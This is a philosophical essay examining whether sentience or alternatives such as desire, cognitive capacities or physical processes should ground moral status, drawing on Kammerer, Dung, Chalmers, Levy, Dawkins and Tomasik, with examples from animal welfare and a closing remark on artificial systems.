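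Dualists can avoid the problem by saying that experience is exactly as it seems. Materialists, in Kammerer's view, resemble someone who wants to keep obeying God while accepting a scientific picture of the world. Either there is no God, and so no commands to obey, or "God" turns out to refer to something natural, such as the whole of nature or aliens running our universe as a simulation. The believer obeyed because God was perfectly good. Nobody has a reason to think the aliens are perfectly good, and they don't seem to be the kind of beings whose wishes create duties.

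The comparison shows how something can turn out to exist and still be useless for the moral purpose people had in mind. It fits pain less well in one respect, because a child who touches a hot stove objects to the burn before learning any doctrine about it. The believer's idea of God's goodness came mostly from doctrine, which the discovery about the aliens refutes.

In earlier work, Kammerer put what he called a "normative challenge" to illusionists. If no pain has ever had the feel that seems to make pain bad, illusionists need another explanation of why surgeons should use anaesthetics. An illusionist might answer that the brain state people mistake for a painful feel is what matters. Kammerer, an illusionist himself, thinks this answer fails, since people thought the state mattered because of a feel it doesn't have. He adds that this state is probably what other materialists call phenomenal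 pain, and that the two camps differ mainly in how they use words. So other materialists can't escape the challenge by rejecting illusionism.

### "Whatever this is, this is really bad"

Dung accepts that introspection misleads us about the nature of experience. But he points out that materialists also think people usually know whether they are in pain or seeing a tomato, and people could hardly know this except by introspection. So introspection is reliable on some questions but not others, and we need to find out whether it is reliable about the badness of pain.

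He suggests that the errors all make experience seem non-physical. But someone can judge "I am in pain" or "this is bad" without taking a view on whether pain is physical. Dung borrows from Luke Muehlhauser the idea that a person with a sore foot judges roughly, "Whatever this is, this is really bad." That person hasn't claimed to know what the pain consists in, so they needn't withdraw the judgment when a neuroscientist tells them. Similarly, people who thought the sun went round the Earth could still tell the time by it.

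Dung argues that our judgment that pain is bad never depended on thinking of pain as non-physical. A critic might object that pain seems bad only because it seems to be more than a physical process, and that nothing about it looks bad once we describe it as making information available throughout the brain. A materialist can reply that this description doesn't make the process look painful either. Anyone who accepts that the process can still hurt should not be surprised if the description also fails to show that it is bad.

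Dung also mentions David Rosenthal's view that people may find consciousness irreducible mainly because of their culture and history. If Rosenthal is right, we can learn little about introspection itself from that mistake, and we would have less reason to distrust the judgment that pain is bad.

Kammerer's 2024 reply to Dung begins with how certain people are that pain is bad. A mistake in the Bible is a serious problem for someone who takes every word to be God's, but not for someone who thinks it contains some historical truth. Similarly, anyone who considered the badness of pain beyond doubt should be shaken, while people who had only modest trust in introspection could carry on much as before.

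He adds that people probably felt so certain because they thought they knew their pains immediately, with no process in between that could go wrong. This immediacy is one of the features that materialists say pain only seems to have. He compares this certainty to trusting a friend because of a letter that describes her as uniquely reliable. If the letter turns out to be wrong, you should trust her less, even if you have never caught her in a mistake.

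Kammerer also objects to how Dung sorts the errors. He argues that introspective errors all make experience seem special, unlike anything else in the brain, as well as non-physical. Sentientists need to claim that felt pain is bad in a way that the most similar unfelt state is not, which Kammerer calls "distinctive sentientism". This claim also makes experience special, so he groups it with the errors. He says Dung defends only the weaker claim that consciousness sometimes contributes to value. Men have rights, but the sexist wrongly thinks they have rights women lack. Likewise, felt pain could matter without mattering more than its unfelt counterpart.

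Kammerer expects his opponents to propose another way of sorting the errors, and he admits that it is hard to say how much justification they have lost. His points about certainty seem right, but sentientists still have ordinary, fallible evidence, which is all anyone has for most moral beliefs, including the belief that slavery is wrong.

The point about unfelt pain is more damaging, although it doesn't depend on materialism. A person who attends to a toothache may learn that it is bad, but not that an unfelt state would be less bad, because they can't attend to an unfelt state. People make that comparison by considering cases such as a patient under anaesthetic. Dung compares an unhappy patient who has locked-in syndrome, and so is awake but can't move, with a patient in a coma. Kammerer would answer that our judgments about these cases use a concept of experience that came from introspection.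 Perhaps they do, but materialists would presumably still want anaesthetic after giving up every theory of pain's special nature.

Kammerer also has a tentative explanation of how people became so sure about pain. He suspects they first saw value in the things around them, so that a cold drink seemed good in itself and a predator bad in itself. Philosophers such as Democritus and Epicurus doubted that things in the world could have such values and located them in experience instead, where they could be exactly what they seemed. After Galileo, people located colours in experience too. If materialism implies that even experiences don't have colours in the way they seem to, Kammerer thinks we should probably conclude the same about value. This history is speculative, and even if it is right, the belief it explains could still be true.

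### Whether anything can be meaningful to a being that feels nothing

Chalmers tries to explain why consciousness should matter. He finds it plausible that a being has moral status because things can go well or badly for it, which philosophers call having welfare. That leaves the question of why welfare should require consciousness. Hedonists have a simple answer, since they think only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse.

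Chalmers rejects hedonism because of Robert Nozick's experience machine, which could give a person the experience of any life they liked. Someone outside the machine could have the same experiences as someone inside it and still have a better life. On other theories, a life goes well if the person's desires are satisfied, or if it contains goods such as knowledge and friendship. But a being without experience might have unconscious desires and knowledge, and these theories don't explain why those wouldn't count.

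His own proposal, which he calls speculative, is that things can be genuinely meaningful, and therefore valuable, only to a conscious being. A scientist's discovery may be worth more to her than the pleasure of making it, but it can be worth something to her only because she is conscious. He suggests that consciousness may make this possible by acquainting a being with things, since a thing must be something to a being before it can be good for that being.

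Uriah Kriegel holds a similar view. Levy describes the thought experiment behind it, which Kriegel adapted from Charles Siewert. God offers to grant all your ambitions, including writing a book that wins you a Nobel Prize, if you give up all phenomenal consciousness. You would think and act as before but feel nothing. Kriegel says this would be no better for him than if God destroyed him and replaced him with a duplicate. He might accept the offer for his readers' sake, but not for his own.

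Kriegel also thinks that a life in the experience machine would be worth little. Levy finds this combination of views puzzling. If writing the book has no value for a person who feels nothing, and the mere experience of writing it has little, he doesn't see why the two together should have so much. Kriegel suggests that experience unlocks a value already in the achievement. Gwen Bradford suggests that it does so by uniting the achievement with the person.

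Levy replies that access consciousness could do the uniting. It makes information about the achievement available to the systems that plan, remember and decide, and these systems are a large part of what a person is. He thinks Bradford begs the question by giving the job to phenomenal consciousness, and he finds the same fault in several related arguments:

- Bradford imagines a prisoner who wants his children to flourish. They do, but he can't find this out, and she says he would be much better off if he were aware of it. Levy answers that what the prisoner lacks is information.
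- Diane O'Leary and Kriegel base a person's special claim to respect on the privacy of experience. Levy answers that his thoughts about giraffes are just as private, whether or not they feel like anything.
- Siewert argues that people make their remarks their own only if they experience endorsing them. Levy imagines Donald, who thinks normally while his phenomenal consciousness comes and goes, and who makes racist remarks that he stands by. Nobody would excuse the remarks he made while it was off.

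The prisoner and Donald are good replies because they separate the feeling from the function, and the function seems to be what matters. Levy does not discuss Chalmers's proposal, but the same objection could be raised against it. If "meaningful" means that a being has goals and judges some things important to those goals, a zombie could find things meaningful. If it means that there is something it is like for the being to care about these things, the proposal comes close to repeating the claim it was supposed to explain. Chalmers can still appeal to his judgments about zombies, but then those judgments support the explanation, rather than the explanation supporting them.

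Levy doubts that reactions to God's offer tell us much about value. The heroes of Homer's *Iliad* seem to have prized glory above life, and they might have taken the offer for their own sakes. Achilles may have disagreed, since in the *Odyssey*, after his death, he says he would rather work the land for a poor man than be king of all the dead. Levy reports that his own experiences seem faint compared with what other philosophers describe, and that the feel of John Coltrane's saxophone isn't what makes a solo uplifting for him. But he makes an exception for pain, which seems bad to him largely because of how it feels. His argument therefore works better against the claim that nothing matters without consciousness than against the claim that felt pain matters.

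### Desires defined by what they do

Kammerer thinks ethics could survive without sentience. He suggests that pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop and it doesn't. Carruthers also favours basing our concern for animals on their desires. A philosopher could instead follow Kant and start from reasons, but Kammerer spends more time on desire because it applies easily to animals.

People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia say they feel pain but don't mind it. That fits the proposal, on which a pain that nobody wants to stop would not be bad. But it also fits affective sentientism, because such a pain may not feel unpleasant.

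Unlike sentience, desire can be defined by what it does. Roughly, an animal desires something if it is in a state that moves it to bring that thing about, given how it understands its situation. On this definition, a crow fleeing a hawk wants to escape, whether or not its brain has anything like a human cortex. There would usually be a fact about what the crow wanted, and a biologist could discover it by ordinary methods. So desire seems to divide beings into groups better than sentience does, and to make it easier to tell which group a being belongs to.

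It does less well when we ask how simple a desire can be. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from some poisons, and Kammerer notes that on some accounts it can value one state of affairs over another. What Harry Frankfurt called caring is at the other extreme. A gardener who cares about an old tree wants it to thrive and also wants to go on wanting this. Kammerer thinks there are many kinds of desire between these two, that they differ in several ways at once, and that the more sophisticated ones matter more. He advises against looking for another single criterion to replace sentience, and prefers moral concepts that people can refine as they learn more about minds.

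This is sensible advice, but it means desire wouldn't give us a threshold. If bacteria count even slightly, nearly everything alive is on the scale, and we need to know how much each position on it counts. A person's gut contains tens of trillions of bacteria. If each one's wants counted for a trillionth as much as a dog's, and we could add them up, a course of antibiotics could be worse than killing a dog. Kammerer could say that such wants count for nothing, or that no number of them adds up to a dog's. Either answer would bring back something like a threshold, and he would have to say where it falls.

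"Desire" may also refer to more than one thing. Someone can want a thing without liking it, as when an addict craves a drug that no longer gives any pleasure, and Smithies and Chalmers disagree about whether wanting alone is enough. This is a smaller problem than the choice between a function and its neurons, because wanting and liking are both familiar and people can argue about which of them matters. It could still affect how we classify many simple animals, which may be moved to act without liking anything.

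It is also unclear why desires should matter. Thirst, dread and homesickness seem important partly because of how they feel. If materialists should distrust their sense that pain is bad, they should presumably distrust their sense that these feelings matter too. Kammerer responds by removing everything phenomenal from the concept of desire, so that doubts about introspection don't affect whatever reasons remain for caring about desires. It isn't obvious how many do. If a psychoanalyst convinced a student that he unconsciously wanted to fail an exam, few people would congratulate him on failing, though that may be because he also consciously wanted to pass. Radioman's urge to turn on radios raises the same doubt.

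Kammerer says that when a creature desires something, that thing starts to matter to it. Chalmers says something similar about consciousness, but the two disagree about whether anything can matter to a creature that feels nothing. Chalmers feels that Vulcans' desires are enough for moral status, but he doesn't feel this about zombies, even though he is willing to grant that they have desires. So replacing sentience with desire doesn't avoid the dispute about what consciousness adds. Kammerer can reply that he never promised certainty about desire, and that sentience is now no more certain.

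### Asking animals what they want

Marian Dawkins has a more practical version of this approach. She proposes setting sentience aside for now and relying on things such as what animals want. Unlike Kammerer, who would make the change permanent, she thinks sentience may still turn out to be highly relevant to how we should treat animals.

Researchers can find out what an animal wants by letting it choose. Suppose a hen can walk into a pen with a bare wire floor or one covered in wood shavings. If she nearly always picks the shavings, she prefers them, but she may not care very much. The researcher can then put a door in front of the shavings and make it heavier each day until she stops pushing it open. If she will push almost as hard for shavings as she does for food when she is hungry, she probably does care about them.

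The octopuses that came to prefer a chamber where they had received lidocaine were making a choice of this kind. Birch treated the result as evidence about what the octopuses felt. Someone who follows Kammerer could treat it only as evidence of what they wanted, without taking the more doubtful step from wanting to feeling. Of the replacements for sentience, wanting has the clearest method for telling which beings qualify.

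The method has limits. A hen can choose only between the options she is given, and she may avoid shavings at first because they are unfamiliar. Animals, like people, also choose things that harm them. And a choice doesn't by itself show that anything matters to the chooser. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, and an engineer could make it push a heavy door to get there. Dawkins can say that hens are different because they may well be conscious, but Kammerer can't, so he needs to explain why a hen's wants matter more than the vacuum cleaner's, perhaps by pointing to their complexity.

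### Minds that count for what they can do

Levy would base moral status mainly on what a mind can do, which includes having access consciousness and a point of view, making plans and standing by what it says. He allows that phenomenal consciousness may contribute something, especially with pain, but doubts that it is the main ground.

One of Levy's reasons concerns mice. Kriegel and O'Leary think phenomenal consciousness gives each of us a dignity that nobody may trade away for other people's benefit. Mice are almost certainly conscious, so they would have this dignity too, and a farmer would not be allowed to set traps to protect grain that many people depended on. Letting dignity vary with the richness of experience wouldn't help, because for all we know mantis shrimps have richer visual experience than we do. Their eyes have between 12 and 16 kinds of light-sensitive cell, while humans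 have three kinds for colour. Levy thinks human beings matter more because their thinking is more complex. His objection is a problem for anyone who gives full human dignity to every conscious being, but not for Chalmers, who is attracted to the view that full moral status requires conscious thought.

Researchers can investigate the capacities Levy proposes without first solving the problem of consciousness. But he doesn't say how much of each a being needs, so his proposal offers several scales but no threshold. He also has to explain why these capacities would matter in a being that feels nothing. He accepts that they would, and suspects that dissecting the robot child that Kagan and Kriegel argued about would wrong it almost as much as dissecting a human child would wrong that child.

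Siewert objects that a zombie's desires could never be satisfied, because when he wants the sun on his face, he wants the feeling. Levy answers that a being can have some hopeless desires, such as his own to play football for Arsenal, and still do well overall. He also thinks that people may be wrong about how much of what they want is a feeling. Friendship seems to require some warmth towards one's friends, but he suggests that the warmth could play its part without being felt. People with prosopagnosia, who have trouble recognising faces, still react emotionally to familiar ones, but they can't use the reaction to tell who is in front of them, which suggests that they aren't conscious of it. The example shows that an emotional reaction can happen without being felt, but not that anyone would want a friendship in which every reaction was like that.

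### Valuing physical processes directly

Brian Tomasik, in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, goes further and values physical processes themselves. Scientists can compare people's reports of how strongly they feel with what their brains are doing at the time. Once we know which processes go with reports of pleasure and pain, we can look for similar ones elsewhere and decide how much we care about them. He thinks this would, in principle, leave out nothing of ethical importance.

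It might even reveal things we now miss. The parts of the brain that produce speech and deliberate thought can't access most of what happens in the rest of it. Tomasik suggests that some processes in our heads may have "suffered" without our knowing. He thinks that judging an emotion to be conscious adds only a little reflection to an already complicated process, so he sees no good reason to care only about the emotions we judge to be conscious. On this approach, the unfelt states of a patient under anaesthetic could be a real worry.

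On Tomasik's view, there would be no dividing line. He thinks plants and bacteria have some ethical significance, and that even elementary physical operations might have a tiny amount of value. He adds that how much to care about them is a choice, and that someone could legitimately care only about systems as complex as animal brains. Scientists could discover which processes a being contains, but they could not show that one person's choice was better than another's. Tomasik accepts this because he regards all value as a projection.

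Kammerer's method also depends on introspection more than it may seem. It begins with people's reports of pleasure and pain, which determine which processes we look for in fish. If he is right to distrust our judgment that pain is bad, he should also distrust a search that starts from those reports.

Tomasik gives one good practical reason to think in physical terms. People who believed, like Descartes, that animals were machines without feelings could watch a dog struggle while it was being cut open and conclude that nothing bad was happening. Someone who considers what is happening in the dog's brain has to admit that a lot of aversive processing is taking place, and can't dismiss it just by declaring that the dog isn't conscious.

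### What would change in practice

Carruthers says that "much can remain unchanged" if we stop asking which animals are conscious. People who think they should prevent bad things from happening to animals can carry on as before, whatever their reasons. Kammerer disagrees that this holds whatever their reasons, because many people care about animals' pain on the grounds that they are certain their own pain is bad and infer that an animal's must be too. If they give up that certainty, they can't unknowingly keep relying on it, and they have to find another justification.

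Many ordinary practices would stay the same after the change, because animals want to avoid most things that hurt them. Practices would differ where feeling or wanting is present without the other, or where one is easier to establish than the other.

| Practice | If sentience is the threshold | If frustrated desires are what count |
|---|---|---|
| Operating on a patient without an anaesthetic | Wrong, because it hurts | Wrong, because the patient wants it to stop |
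| Boiling a live crab | Wrong if the crab feels it | Wrong if the crab wants to get out, whether or not it feels anything |
| Destroying a blob that experiences only brightness | Wrong on the consciousness version | Not wrong, because the blob wants nothing |
| Thwarting a machine that has goals but no experiences | Not wrong for the machine's sake | Wrong to some degree |
| Disinfecting a kitchen | Not wrong | Very slightly wrong, if bacteria have desires |

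If desires mattered morally instead of consciousness, the British ban on boiling crabs alive could still be justified, but it would need different evidence. Of the eight criteria that Birch and his colleagues used, the three about nociceptors and brain anatomy would matter much less. Two others would matter more, because an animal that weighs a shock against good food, or learns where to find a painkiller when injured, is showing what it wants. The reviewers had high confidence that true crabs meet five of the eight criteria, but these two are not among them, largely for lack of good research. Officials would therefore have to commission more choice tests on crabs, but could ignore theories of consciousness.

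Consciousness researchers might be worse off. Kammerer remarks that they like to stress the moral importance of their subject, and that this may help them get funding.

The largest change would probably concern artificial systems. Engineers can investigate whether a system has goals, plans or access to its own information even if nobody agrees on whether it feels anything, which is what a sentientist would want to know first. Levy thinks we will probably soon have good reason to treat some such systems as moral beings, long before anyone settles the debates about phenomenal consciousness.
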